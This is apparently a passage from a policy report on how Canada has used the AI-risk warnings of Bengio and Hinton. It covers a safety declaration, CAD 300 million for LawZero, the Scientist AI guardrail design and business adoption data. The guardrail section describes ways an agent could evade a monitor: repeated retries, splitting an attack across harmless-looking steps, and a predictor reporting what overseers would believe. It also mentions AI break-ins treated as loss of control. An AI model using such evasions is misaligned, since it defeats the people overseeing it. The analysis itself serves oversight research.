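The declaration's strongest sentence has the least practical force in Canada. It commits signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, under the oversight of those authorities. The Canadian AI Safety Institute cannot make a company hand over a model or change it, and no other Canadian authority can impose such standards. Canada cannot keep its promise to enforce them unless Parliament gives some body those powers.

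The signatories seem to have been editing the text until the end. Canada's copy lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as matters needing immediate results, and the Dutch copy adds verification. Bengio had raised the verification of international agreements at the UN a year earlier and would probably have welcomed the addition, but it isn't known who asked for it.

The passages that match Bengio's requests don't show that he inspired them either, because many others were making the same requests by then. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that at the same Security Council meeting, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards and a fast way to report and classify incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for systems to evaluate frontier models and verify what states were doing. Altman also said that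 companies shouldn't build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe, which is close to Bengio's demand for proof before training.

Neither text includes licences or compulsory insurance, the main measures that would point to Bengio as a source because other people were less likely to suggest them.

### Other reasons for the change

Canada went from a statement about AI adoption at Kananaskis to one about loss of control in Paris. Bengio's advice hardly changed in that time, so it alone cannot explain the shift.

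The summer's AI incidents best explain the timing of the 20 countries' statement, which lists the break-ins near the start. The Canadian Press notes that warnings like Bengio's had largely dropped out of the headlines when Trump took office and countries including Canada began to concentrate on AI's economic benefits. The warnings returned to the headlines in September 2026 with Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the executives' calls for a slower pace. By then AI was hard for governments to avoid at the UN. New York University's Center on International Cooperation remarked in the subtitle of its review of the week, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), that AI was everywhere.

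Still, alarm and advice are hard to separate completely. As co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, Bengio was among those who told governments that a break-in at an AI company, which could have been taken for ordinary hacking, was an early case of loss of control.

Some governments also worry about depending on a few foreign companies. Macron told the General Assembly that every region should develop its own computing power and models, and that governments must be able to audit AI systems "rather than depend on a handful of private actors". In September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen named Canada as a partner for work on model evaluation, verification and early warning. Canada has similar worries about foreign suppliers, and it has Cohere to promote. Sovereignty therefore helps explain why Ottawa would join Europeans in building shared tests, but it is a poor explanation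 for joining a call to slow AI down. The French finance minister, Roland Lescure, said that such calls served the American companies already in the lead.

Canada's relations with Washington had also changed. In June 2025 Carney was seeking a trade deal with Trump, and within two weeks of the summit Canada dropped a tax on digital services that Trump disliked. By January 2026 Carney was telling the World Economic Forum in Davos that the old international order had ruptured and that middle powers had to act together. A coalition on AI without the United States fits that policy so well that Carney might have joined it whatever his scientists thought. Støre, who spent a day in Ottawa with Carney that September, complained to Zeff and colleagues that Trump seemed to care only about beating China.

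All of this probably mattered. The incidents gave governments a reason to act in September, and the rift with Washington made it easier for Canada to sign without the Americans. Bengio and Hinton had helped make the danger familiar, but they had done so in Norway and Finland as much as in Canada.

### What real use of the scientists would look like

A country can use an expert's standing in diplomacy by appointing the expert to represent it. Britain made the technology investor Matt Clifford one of the prime minister's representatives for the Bletchley summit, and France made Anne Bouverot, a former telecommunications executive, its special envoy for the 2025 Paris summit. Both travelled and negotiated for their governments. Canada has not given Hinton or Bengio such a post. Bengio signed at Paris on behalf of his laboratory, and Carney signed for Canada.

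There are good reasons for that. Bengio could hardly argue Canada's case while co-chairing the UN's scientific panel, and Hinton, who calls himself an amateur at policy, might not want the job.

A fairer test is therefore whether the scientists' ideas appear in what Canadian diplomats propose. If Canada had asked in Paris for compulsory insurance or proof of safety before training, drafts containing the request would be strong evidence that Ottawa was using Bengio's advice, even if other governments had struck it out. A record of Canadian officials citing his work to win over a reluctant government would also count. So would a plan to give the technology stability board powers that the FSB lacks, such as inspecting laboratories, but Carney has apparently published no such plan.

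Canada and Germany have promised money for the laboratory LawZero, and Canadian officials could cite that in any negotiation. But the promise doesn't set out what Canada thinks companies should have to do. António Guterres has asked countries to work towards a common framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, and Canada would have to put its own position in writing to negotiate one.

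## Public money for Bengio's laboratory, LawZero

Canada and Germany together offered LawZero up to CAD 300 million, six times what the Canadian AI Safety Institute receives under AI for All. The offer is still the largest thing Ottawa has done for either scientist's cause. The money is for a design that Bengio began developing before the laboratory existed.

### A laboratory outside the companies

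Bengio launched LawZero on 3 June 2025 with US$30 million from donors. Zeff (2025), in *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero, a nonprofit AI safety lab*, names four of them: Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype; Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google; Open Philanthropy; and the Future of Life Institute. The name refers to the Zeroth Law of Robotics, a rule in Isaac Asimov's science fiction that puts protecting humanity above a robot's other duties. Mila housed the project at first and still helps run it.

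Two of these donors, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, had organised or funded the campaigns of 2023. Tallinn, who co-founded the institute, was also an early investor in Anthropic. There is therefore more reason than in 2023 to ask whether Bengio's views and his donors' views are independent, though these ties are not evidence against the research.

LawZero says it is a non-profit because commercial and government pressure can compromise safety. A laboratory with nothing to sell can spend years on a design that may never make money.

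LawZero had 15 staff at its launch, and Bengio expected its US$30 million to last about 18 months, until roughly the end of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* reports that a Gates Foundation grant for new benchmarks and algorithms brought the total to just over US$35 million by late August 2025. Bengio told the Guardian at the launch that he wanted to demonstrate LawZero's method first, and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to fund it at the scale of the leading models.

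### An AI that predicts and does nothing else

Companies build today's agents by training a network to imitate human writing and then rewarding it for completing tasks or giving answers that people like. Bengio distrusts both steps. Human writing contains plenty of deception and self-protection, and a network that imitates it well may reproduce them. Rewards rarely capture everything that engineers want.

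He and a dozen co-authors proposed an alternative in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a paper of February 2025. They break agency down into intelligence, goals and the means to act on the world. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence and have as little as possible of the other two. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The system treats what people write as evidence to explain. If a thousand web pages call a drug harmless, a chatbot trained on them will tend to repeat it. Scientist AI should consider several explanations, including that the drug is harmless and that its maker paid for the pages.
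2. One part, the world model, generates theories that could account for the evidence. It gives each theory a probability, which is higher if the theory is simple and fits the data.
3. Another part, the inference machine, answers questions of the form "how probable is X, given Y?" It averages the answers that the different theories give, weighted by how probable each theory is. There are far too many theories to list, so engineers train a neural network to approximate the average.
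4. The system reports the probability and stops. It has no task to complete and keeps no memory from one question to the next, so it cannot carry out a plan over time.

The argument that such a system would have no goals rests on step 3. Given a body of evidence and a set of starting assumptions, probability theory allows only one correct answer to each question. If training rewards only closeness to that answer, a system that distorted its answers to influence events would score worse. Bengio has compared such a system to a psychologist who can predict what a dangerous person will do without sharing that person's aims.

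LawZero has two main uses in mind for it. Scientists could ask it to propose and assess hypotheses, and companies could use it as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acts, the guardrail would estimate the probability that the action will cause harm, and would block the action if the estimate is above a threshold that people have set.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent that looks after a hospital's computers proposes to delete a large folder to free up space. The hospital blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of serious harm. The numbers below are invented, but the design calls for this kind of arithmetic.

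| Theory about the folder | Chance of harm if the theory is true | Probability at first | Probability after new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old duplicates that nobody needs | 0.1% | 90% | 95.3% |
| Duplicates that some staff still use | 10% | 8% | 4.7% |
| The only copy of some patients' records | 95% | 2% | 0.02% |

At first the estimate is 0.90 × 0.001 + 0.08 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.95, or about 2.8%, with most of the risk coming from the least likely theory. The guardrail blocks the deletion even though the folder is probably rubbish.

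Then a technician finds a log entry recording a copy of the folder on a second server. Such an entry is likely if the files are old duplicates (say 90%), less likely if staff are still changing them (50%), and very unlikely if this is the only copy (1%). Multiplying each theory's probability by its figure, then scaling the results to add up to 100%, gives the last column. The estimated risk falls to about 0.6%, and the guardrail allows the deletion.

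An average can still mislead if the most probable theories are wrong. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and six colleagues proposed that the guardrail use the risk predicted by the most worrying theory that is still plausible. A result in probability theory justifies this. If the true theory is on the list and starts with a probability of 10%, the chance that evidence will ever push it below 1% is at most one in ten. A guardrail that considers every theory above 1% is therefore unlikely to have discarded the true theory.

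This stricter rule changes the decision in the hospital. After the technician's discovery, the theory that some staff still use the files has a probability of 4.7% and predicts a 10% chance of harm, so the guardrail keeps blocking the deletion. If the hospital wants to be 99.9% sure of keeping the true theory, rather than 90%, it has to consider theories as improbable as 0.01%. The theory about patient records then counts again, and the estimated risk is 95%. The drawback of such caution is that people will switch off a guardrail that blocks nearly everything.

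The threshold is also difficult to set because small risks add up. An agent that took a thousand actions, each with a 0.6% risk of harm, would do harm about six times. A sensible limit has to depend on how bad the harm would be and how often the agent acts, and neither the mathematics nor Scientist AI can determine how much risk a hospital or a government should accept.

### The safety case

In 2023, Bengio and Hinton asked AI companies to make safety cases for their systems, and LawZero has now done so for its own design. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI*, published on 3 July 2026, reports that LawZero has a formal safety case for a non-agentic AI that would monitor other models and block them. Hinton and Bengio also wanted outsiders to examine such documents, and outsiders should examine LawZero's before a hospital or a bank relies on it.

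LawZero had not yet tested Scientist AI at a realistic scale that summer. On 27 July LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia, the chip company, had donated computing resources, which it called essential to "training and evaluating core components" of Scientist AI at scale. The 2024 paper had tested versions of the guardrail only on a toy problem, in which a simulated agent chooses between levers that may explode. Such a test can show that the mathematics works as intended when all the theories are known, but not that a large neural network will give accurate probabilities about a cyberattack.

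LawZero makes a stronger claim on its home page, offering "strong safety guarantees" and predictions that people can fully interpret and audit. The published mathematics supports a narrower guarantee, which holds if the true theory, or one close to it, is among those the system considers, if the neural network calculates the probabilities correctly, and if people have defined harm properly. Each condition is a research problem. Bengio told MPs that the AI companies lack a mathematical guarantee, but until LawZero has solved all three problems, he can't promise one for Scientist AI either.

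### Can the checker keep up?

Bengio told the Guardian that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. LawZero would then need models as capable as those of the leading companies, with a small fraction of their money. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in 2024 that models costing around US$1 billion to train were already under way. Canada and Germany have together committed a little over US$200 million to LawZero, which also has to cover salaries and offices.

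Bengio answers that LawZero would begin with AI models that anyone can download, so it need not pay to train one from nothing. He also argues that more computing power should make Scientist AI both more accurate and safer, because its estimates would move closer to the correct probabilities, whereas more power makes a badly aligned agent more dangerous. Starting with a downloaded model saves money, but that model has already learned to imitate people, which LawZero wants to avoid. The gains in accuracy and safety depend on someone providing the computing power.

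Even a guardrail as capable as the agent it checks has the harder job. If it wrongly passes one harmful action in 10,000, an agent that tries 10,000 variations has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Trying again after each refusal is enough, even if the agent has no intention to deceive. A guardrail could reduce the danger by giving no reasons for its refusals and calling in a person after a few of them. An agent could also spread an attack over many steps that each look harmless, so the guardrail would have to assess whole sequences of actions and, when several agents work together, their combined actions.

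### Turning a predictor into an agent

Someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent, as hobbyists did with a passive model using Auto-GPT. They could ask it which of a hundred actions is most likely to make a company's shares rise, have a simple program carry out that action, and repeat. The combined system would pursue a goal even though Scientist AI itself has none. Bengio and his co-authors accept that this is possible.

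The writer Gwern Branwen made an economic version of the objection in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argued that customers and companies will tend to prefer agents to systems that only advise, because agents do more useful work and can learn faster by choosing what to try next. Companies have since put enormous effort into agents, as he expected. This is a strong argument against replacing agents with Scientist AI, but a much weaker one against the guardrail, which assumes that companies will build agents anyway.

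A more technical worry is that a predictor may learn to tell people what they would believe, which in training usually matches the truth. The Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit, described the problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021) with a story about an AI that guards a diamond. A thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows one. People checking the AI's answers would see the diamond on the screen and mark "the diamond is safe" as correct. An AI trained on their marks could learn to report what the screen shows, even when the diamond is gone.

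LawZero's reply is that Scientist AI is designed to distinguish "someone says the diamond is safe" from "the diamond is safe". It can learn the difference from cases where people know the truth independently, such as mathematical proofs and experimental results. It is not yet known whether it will still make the distinction where nobody can check, which is where a guardrail for a very capable agent has to work.

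A company may also decline to use the guardrail, because it takes computing time and will sometimes stop an agent from doing what a customer paid for. Insurance or liability laws, or a rule requiring an independent check on agents, could give companies a reason to use it anyway. Bengio has asked Ottawa for laws of this kind. If a government pays for the guardrail but leaves its use to companies, it is relying on them to adopt something that slows their products down.

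### From a line in a declaration to CAD 300 million

The agreement through which Canada and Germany came to support LawZero began as an economic one. The two countries set up a Digital Alliance on 8 December 2025, when Solomon and the German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, met at a G7 ministers' meeting in Montreal. The alliance planned to start with a joint declaration on AI, which the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies* (2025) describes as meant to encourage "commercialization and adoption" in both countries.

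The ministers signed that declaration in Munich on 14 February 2026 and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance the same day to reduce dependence on foreign technology. Most of the declaration concerns computing infrastructure, research, business and skills. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) reports that the ministers also discussed working with research organisations, including LawZero, on AI that is safe by design, and that the declaration names this as a potential area for future cooperation.

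Five days later, at an event alongside the AI summit in New Delhi, Solomon went further, saying that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero, which was starting a campaign to raise money and grow to more than 200 staff. Hemmadi reported that LawZero could not yet say how much it wanted from the federal government or in total. The Gentle Light's *Ottawa plans major investment in LawZero to support AI safety*, a summary on a small news site, cites an unnamed source for a figure of more than $100 million.

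The two governments announced the money on 16 September at ALL IN, a Montreal AI conference that had made Germany its country of the year. Bengio's warnings were back in the news, which may have helped draw attention to the announcement, but the letter of intent was already seven months old. Solomon deserves credit for Canada's decision to support LawZero while AI safety was out of fashion.

LawZero's release (2026) announced "a commitment of up to $300M in joint funding", though headlines said that the laboratory had received CAD 300 million. How the two countries will divide the cost does not appear to be public. If The Gentle Light's figure was in Canadian dollars and still held in September, Canada would be paying at least a third. There also appears to be no public list of conditions, timetable or record of a payment by early December.

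A gap between a funding commitment and a final agreement is normal. In December 2024 Ottawa announced up to CAD 240 million to help Cohere buy computing power (Government of Canada's *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere* (2024)). The Government of Canada (2025) finalised that investment about three months later, as part of a CAD 725 million project. LawZero's commitment was not yet three months old in early December, and it involves two governments, so the lack of a final agreement is no sign of trouble. However, outsiders cannot yet say what LawZero has agreed to in return.

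### What the money is for

According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026), LawZero plans to open an office in Berlin, hire more researchers in several countries, and set up dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada with two Canadian data centre companies, Hypertec and 5C. LawZero says it needs the computing power to do its research at scale, and that the arrangement will keep its critical infrastructure and expertise in Canada.

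These plans would quickly use up even a large grant. If 200 employees cost CAD 200,000 a year each, which is modest for AI researchers, payroll alone would take CAD 40 million a year. The full commitment would cover that for seven and a half years, with nothing left for computers. LawZero will probably have to keep raising money, and the governments in office in Ottawa and Berlin at the time will have some influence over it.

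The plans also serve purposes that have little to do with catastrophic risk. Part of the public money will presumably reach Hypertec and 5C, and AI for All already lists Hypertec among the firms on which Canada's AI supply chain depends. Germany gets a research office in Berlin. A minister who didn't believe Bengio's warnings could still defend the grant as a way to create jobs and keep a famous scientist's laboratory in Canada. That makes the funding easier to keep if the government changes, but it also makes the grant weak evidence of what ministers believe.

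### Insulated from whom?

LawZero has said that it is a non-profit to be insulated from "market and government pressures", BetaKit reports. ISED uses nearly the same words in AI for All, with "political" in place of "government". In the equivalent sentence on its home page in December 2026, LawZero thanks "generous donors and government partners" and mentions insulation only from market pressures. The shorter version may just be an edit, but it is more accurate, because LawZero hopes to get most of its budget from two states and is more exposed to pressure from them than when it relied on donations.

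Governments can usually influence people they fund without giving orders. A promise of "up to" a certain sum lets the government pay less, and researchers who will later apply for renewal have a reason to avoid embarrassing a minister. Bengio's seat on Carney's council adds to the exposure, because he will advise the government on making AI safer while his laboratory depends on it. There is no sign that anyone behaved improperly, but the council should require him to step aside when it discusses money for safety research.

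Bengio has kept speaking out so far. A week after the CAD 300 million announcement, he asked the Security Council for licensing of frontier AI, which neither Canada nor Germany had introduced. Because two governments fund LawZero, neither can easily redirect its work alone. LawZero's *Team* page lists a board chair, three other directors and two governors of a global advisory council, with no seat reserved for a government.

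LawZero is not fully insulated from the market either. Nvidia, which has given it computing time, sells chips to the companies whose agents Scientist AI is meant to restrain, and would lose business if governments took Bengio's advice and slowed those companies down. The donation gives Nvidia no control over the research, and LawZero could hardly do without such help, but it shows how difficult it is to work on advanced AI without depending on the industry.

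### A strategic asset or a public good

ISED's AI for All puts LawZero and Cohere on the same page, titled "Canada at the Frontier". It describes Cohere as providing the "commercial capability" and LawZero as the institution "working to make that frontier safe for everyone". The preceding page says Canada will treat both kinds of work "as strategic assets" anchored on Canadian soil. Solomon used similar language in September, when he said that investing in Scientist AI would strengthen "Canada’s sovereign AI capacity" and have the next generation of AI built "on Canadian terms".

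In announcing an earlier grant, LawZero wrote that AI "should be cultivated as a global public good". These aims can be compatible for a while, since public money often pays for research that everyone may use, and Canada would gain jobs and prestige from hosting it. They conflict once the research works. If Scientist AI became a reliable guardrail, the safest course for the world would be to give it to every developer at once, including Chinese and American ones, but an owner of a strategic asset would want to sell it, or at least decide who gets it.

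In 2023 Bengio asked American senators for some secrecy about defences and for oversight shared among several countries, so his position is more complicated than giving everything to everyone. A Canadian and German laboratory is closer to shared oversight than a purely Canadian one would be, though the two governments have not said whether they will share control of anything LawZero invents.

A non-profit can also become commercial gradually. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and in 2019 created a company that could take investors' money, because it could not otherwise pay for enough computing power. LawZero faces the same costs. The funding agreement could guard against such a change by settling who owns the inventions, whether LawZero must publish its results, and whether it may sell exclusive licences. Those terms matter more than the size of the grant, and they would show whether ISED's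 phrase about commercial scale was a condition or only standard ministry language about research.

### His laboratory or his advice

Canada has adopted one of Bengio's recommendations almost unchanged. In his Senate testimony, he proposed non-profit laboratories in several democracies, and Canada and Germany have offered to pay for one. At CAD 300 million, the offer is too large to dismiss as merely an attempt to borrow his prestige.

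But the two governments have accepted Bengio's remedy without his reasons for it. ISED welcomes LawZero as oversight for agents that companies are already deploying, whereas Bengio wants the law to make companies prove they can control agents before deploying them. In the same strategy, ISED promises every post-secondary student access to "trusted AI agents" and Canadian support for models "built with safety at their core", without saying what would make either trustworthy.

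That promise gives Ottawa an inexpensive way to show which it has adopted. The government will choose, or at least approve, the agents that students use. It could require suppliers to use an independent guardrail that checks what those agents do. It could also publish how often the guardrail blocks them, and let LawZero or the safety institute test the results. None of this would require a treaty or permission from Washington.

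## Whether the warnings slowed AI use or hurt Canada's reputation

Some business leaders think Bengio's and Hinton's warnings did harm that funding LawZero cannot undo. Nicole Janssen of AltaML says the warnings left Canadians knowing too little about AI, which slowed its use. Others in the industry told Patriquin that Canada now has a reputation abroad as a scold. Janssen is right only if the warnings left Canadians more afraid or less informed than they would otherwise have been, and companies put off using AI as a result.

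Figures in ISED's AI for All make it sound plausible that the warnings slowed AI use. About 12% of Canadian firms used AI to produce goods or services between mid-2024 and mid-2025. Among small and medium-sized firms it was about 8%, compared with 26% in Germany and 18% in France. Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI and 44th on training and literacy. About 34% of Canadians call AI good for society, 36% call it harmful, and half see it as a threat to humanity. ISED calls low literacy and low trust "the binding constraints" on adoption, but it doesn't blame Hinton or Bengio for either.

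### How far behind Canadian firms are

The comparison with Germany and France is not very reliable. The European figures appear to come from Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, because ISED's highest figure for the Nordic countries, 42%, matches the one The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* gives for Denmark. Eurostat counts firms with ten or more employees, including the largest, and asks about any use of AI. Statistics Canada counts employers of every size and asks only about AI in producing goods or delivering services, so a company whose accountant uses a chatbot could truthfully answer no. ISED therefore seems to have compared Canada's smaller firms with European averages that include large ones.

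ISED's *The SME AI adoption blueprint* also puts AI adoption at about 12.5% among smaller Canadian companies, 16.9% among small German ones and under 10% among small French ones, which would place Canada ahead of France. Its American figures are lower, at 3.4% for firms with 10 to 19 staff, and are probably old. BDC, the federal bank for entrepreneurs, found in *The Digital Transformation of SMEs in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that three in ten Canadian businesses were using generative AI. Estimates for smaller Canadian firms therefore range from 8% to 30%, depending on who ran the survey and how.

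Canada does trail the leaders, though, and counting methods probably don't explain the whole gap. Firms with one to four employees used AI slightly more than the average firm in spring 2026, according to Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), so leaving out the smallest firms wouldn't raise the Canadian figure.

But Canadian firms already lagged in adopting AI before Hinton and Bengio began their campaign in 2023. *Automation Nation*, by the Dais, a Toronto think tank, found that only 3.7% of Canadian firms had deployed AI by 2021. Research Money's *Canadian businesses far behind those in other countries in adopting AI technology* reports that Denmark's rate was then 24% and that Canada ranked 20th of 35 countries among firms with ten or more employees. Business Data Lab's *Prompting Productivity* (2024) gives a more favourable picture,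 placing Canada's earlier rate in the middle of the OECD.

Since then AI use has grown quickly. Statistics Canada found that 6.1% of firms were using AI in spring 2024, 12.2% a year later and 19.2% in spring 2026. The last figure came out on 11 June 2026, a week after the AI for All strategy, which had used the 12% figure. In the EU the share rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20% in 2025. Over that period Canada's rate went from about half the EU's to about 60% of it, but the gap in percentage points widened from 4 to nearly 8.

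Neither measure is decisive, because the surveys differ. Statistics Canada also samples different firms each quarter (Bryan, Sood and Johnston, 2024, *Analysis on expected use of artificial intelligence by businesses in Canada*), so its results can't show whether a company that hesitated in 2023 has since changed its mind. Fast growth in AI use doesn't prove that the warnings had no effect, since growth might have been faster without them. Testing that would require data from similar countries where firms were asked the same questions.

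### Trust in Canada and in countries like it

The ranks for trust and literacy come from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), which put the same questions to about 1,000 people in each of 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The Canadian sample was 1,025, according to KPMG's *Canada lagging global peers in AI trust and literacy* (2025). A survey company recruited respondents from online panels and matched them to each country's adults by age, gender and region. KPMG, which paid for part of the study, sells advice on AI and has reason to want more training, but the University of Melbourne researchers ran the study independently.

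The ranks make small differences look large. On a seven-point scale, trust in AI averaged 3.6 in Canada, Australia and New Zealand, 3.8 in the United States and 3.9 in Britain. About 24% of Canadians had received any training in AI, the same share as in Australia, New Zealand, France, Sweden, Belgium and the Netherlands. Neither Australia nor New Zealand has a resident scientist as famous as Hinton for warning about AI.

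The same team had surveyed 17 of these countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out and several months before Hinton left Google. New Zealand was not among them. The table shows how average answers changed.

| Measure, late 2022 → late 2024 | Canada | Australia | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to rely on AI (out of 7) | 4.0 → 3.6 | 3.9 → 3.5 | 4.1 → 3.7 | 4.2 → 3.9 |
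| Worry about AI (out of 5) | 2.8 → 3.1 | 2.8 → 3.0 | 2.6 → 2.9 | 2.6 → 3.0 |
| Belief that benefits outweigh risks (out of 7) | 4.1 → 3.6 | 4.0 → 3.6 | 4.0 → 3.8 | 4.0 → 3.7 |
| Self-rated knowledge of AI (out of 5) | 2.3 → 2.3 | 2.4 → 2.3 | 2.2 → 2.3 | 2.4 → 2.5 |
| Employees' trust in AI at work (out of 7) | 4.1 → 3.9 | 4.1 → 4.0 | 4.1 → 4.0 | 4.1 → 4.2 |
| Employees who say their employer uses AI | 20% → 62% | 23% → 65% | 20% → 64% | 23% → 70% |

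Canadians became warier of AI after 2022, but so did people in the other countries in the table, by about as much. Canadians' willingness to rely on AI fell by 0.4 points, the same as in Australia and Britain, and their worry rose by less than Americans' did. They rated their own knowledge of AI as low before the warnings and no lower afterwards, which counts against Janssen's argument because it depends on what Canadians know.

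Two rows give her some support. Belief that the benefits outweigh the risks fell more in Canada than in the other three countries, and Canadian employees lost a little trust in AI at work while American employees gained some. With samples of this size, two countries' changes could easily differ by up to about 0.2 points by chance, so the difference from Australia means little on either measure. The difference from the United States on trust at work is probably real. American employers also pulled ahead in using AI.

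A more basic limit is that the table would not show a drop in trust if the warnings had lowered it equally in every English-speaking country. That is possible, since Hinton announced his departure from Google in the New York Times, and British and American audiences have heard him as often as Canadians have, perhaps more. An equal drop would still count against the critics' argument, because Canada would have lost no ground to its competitors.

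ISED reports that half of Canadians see AI as a threat to humanity, which is the figure most relevant to the scientists' message. It doesn't name the survey beside that number, so readers can't check the wording or sample. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, about two weeks after Hinton's resignation became news, 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future. The questions differ, but these figures don't suggest that Canadians are unusually pessimistic about AI.

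### Whether low trust keeps firms from using AI

Even if the warnings had lowered trust, it would not follow that companies used less AI. Finland had the lowest trust score of all 47 countries, at 3.2, but 37.8% of its firms used AI in 2025, the second-highest share in the EU. ISED presents Germany and France as well ahead of Canada, but Germans and French people, at 3.5 each, trust AI no more than Canadians do, and only 20% of Germans have had any training. If low trust and literacy were what held Canadian firms back, they should hold German firms back too.

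The link is stronger among individuals. Gillespie and colleagues found that people who trust AI use it more often, with a correlation of 0.48, where 1 would be perfect. They caution against reading this as cause and effect, and using a tool that works may well build trust in it. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Toronto think tank, counts Canadians among the world's most frequent users of generative AI, though business use remains limited. Fear is therefore not keeping the Canadian public as a whole from using AI.

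The study also gives some support to Bengio's reply to Janssen that growth needs trustworthy AI. In its statistical model, the strongest influence on trust was what people thought of institutions, including whether existing laws were adequate to make AI safe. Canadians rated those laws 3.3 out of 7, down from 3.7 in 2022, and only New Zealanders gave a lower score. Canadians may distrust AI because Ottawa hasn't regulated it, but the low score could also be partly due to Hinton and Bengio, who have spent years telling people that the laws are inadequate. The survey can't separate the two explanations.

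### The reasons firms give

Canadian companies that don't plan to use AI rarely give reasons that Hinton or Bengio talks about. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on expected use of artificial intelligence by businesses in Canada* (2025) reports that two-thirds of firms had no plans to use AI over the coming year. Of these, 78.1% said AI was not relevant to what they sold. Far fewer cited a lack of knowledge about AI (11.3%), privacy or security (8.1%), immature technology (7.6%) or cost (4.7%). Only 2.2% cited laws and regulations, which is unsurprising because Canada has no AI law.

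A year later, the share of firms with no plans to use AI had fallen to 52.7%, according to Investment Executive's *Businesses cheery ahead of trade spat*. Their reasons were much the same: 79.1% saw no application for AI, 10.8% had privacy and security concerns, and 9.9% lacked knowledge. HRD's *Canadian employers remain optimistic about 12-month outlook* (2026) reports that about a quarter of firms now planned to use AI.

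About 5% of all firms (9.9% of 52.7%) have no plans to use AI and cite a lack of knowledge. If the warnings caused all of that ignorance and every one of those firms would otherwise have adopted AI, which are assumptions very generous to Janssen, then without the warnings about 30% of firms would be planning to use AI instead of 25%. That difference is a rough upper limit on the damage the warnings could have done through ignorance.

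Her best argument is that the answer "not relevant" may hide the problem. A builder who has heard a lot about machines taking over and nothing about software that prices a job may sincerely think AI has no use for him. Statistics Canada also doesn't list fear of AI's dangers as a possible answer. Respondents with that fear would have to choose "other reason", which only 1.7% did in 2025, but few people would report a vague unease that way on a business questionnaire.

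Still, headlines that everyone sees can't easily explain the differences in AI use within Canada, where the kind of work a firm does seems to matter far more than the national mood. In spring 2026, 42.3% of firms in information and culture used AI, compared with 4.5% of those in farming, forestry and fishing. City firms used it about twice as often as rural ones. Information and cultural firms were also the most likely to name privacy, regulation and cost as barriers, so worrying about AI evidently goes along with using it.

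Workers give similar answers. *StatCan's first AI workforce survey* (Friesen, 2026) reports that 56% of employees who don't use generative AI said it didn't apply to their jobs, and that a quarter of those who do use it applied it to almost none of their tasks. The Bank of Canada found that about 70% of businesses expected AI to have no material effect on their capital spending in 2026, as one would expect if they hadn't yet found much use for it.

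### Who the press quotes

Patriquin's sources say that Hinton and Bengio drown out other Canadian voices. Counting articles could test this claim about news coverage. Canadian researchers including Fenwick McKelvey and Jonathan Roberge studied the country's press coverage of AI from 2012 to 2021 and found it mostly enthusiastic, with little room for critics. In those years Hinton and Bengio appeared chiefly as the inventors of a promising technology.

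That work gives a baseline but ends before the warnings began. The critics would need a newer count showing that the tone became more negative in Canada than in, say, Australia, and that stories quoting the two men accounted for the difference. Patriquin offers the impressions of people who work in the industry, who follow AI news more closely than most Canadians and may overestimate how much of it the public takes in.

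### Money, researchers and foreign partners

Evidence on Canada's reputation is thinner, and much of it comes from organisations that promote Canadian AI. *Bridging the AI Gap in Canadian SMEs*, from the Diversity Institute at Toronto Metropolitan University, ranks Canada third in the G7 for funding of generative AI companies per head. It ranks Canada fourth in the world for the number of such companies per head, but only eighth for newly created ones. These rankings are respectable, but they include money that investors committed before 2023, so they don't show what effect the warnings had.

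Individual deals since then are better evidence. Cohere, in which Hinton was an early investor, raised US$500 million at a valuation of US$6.8 billion in August 2025, after more than two years of warnings. That December, Microsoft said it would spend CAD 19 billion in Canada between 2023 and 2027. Neither deal proves that Canada's reputation helped. Microsoft was mostly buying computing capacity, for which Canada's cold climate and clean electricity matter more than professors' public statements. But both deals are hard to reconcile with a general flight of investors.

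Montreal's best-known AI disappointment came before the warnings. Element AI, which Bengio co-founded in 2016, raised about US$257 million and sold itself to the American firm ServiceNow in 2020, reportedly for less than that. Nobody at the time blamed talk of extinction. ISED and the C.D. Howe Institute both describe a longer-standing weakness in turning Canada's excellent research into large companies. Canada can also lose researchers because it is short of computing power. Hinton told senators that a former student had left Toronto for a job with far more chips.

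However, the two men clearly drew people to Canada. Janssen herself says so, and David Krueger went to Montreal to study under Bengio because of the dangers of AI as well as the science. Mila's and Vector's records of where applicants come from, and why, would show how many others came for the same reasons and whether safety research attracts more researchers than the warnings put off.

There are some signs that safety work attracts foreign governments too, the strongest being Germany's decision to share the cost of LawZero. ISED says that 11 of the 20 economic and defence partnerships Canada signed in the year before the strategy cover AI, on subjects from safety standards to industrial uses. But ISED credits these partnerships to democratic stability and principled diplomacy, and doesn't say that any partner came because of Hinton or Bengio.

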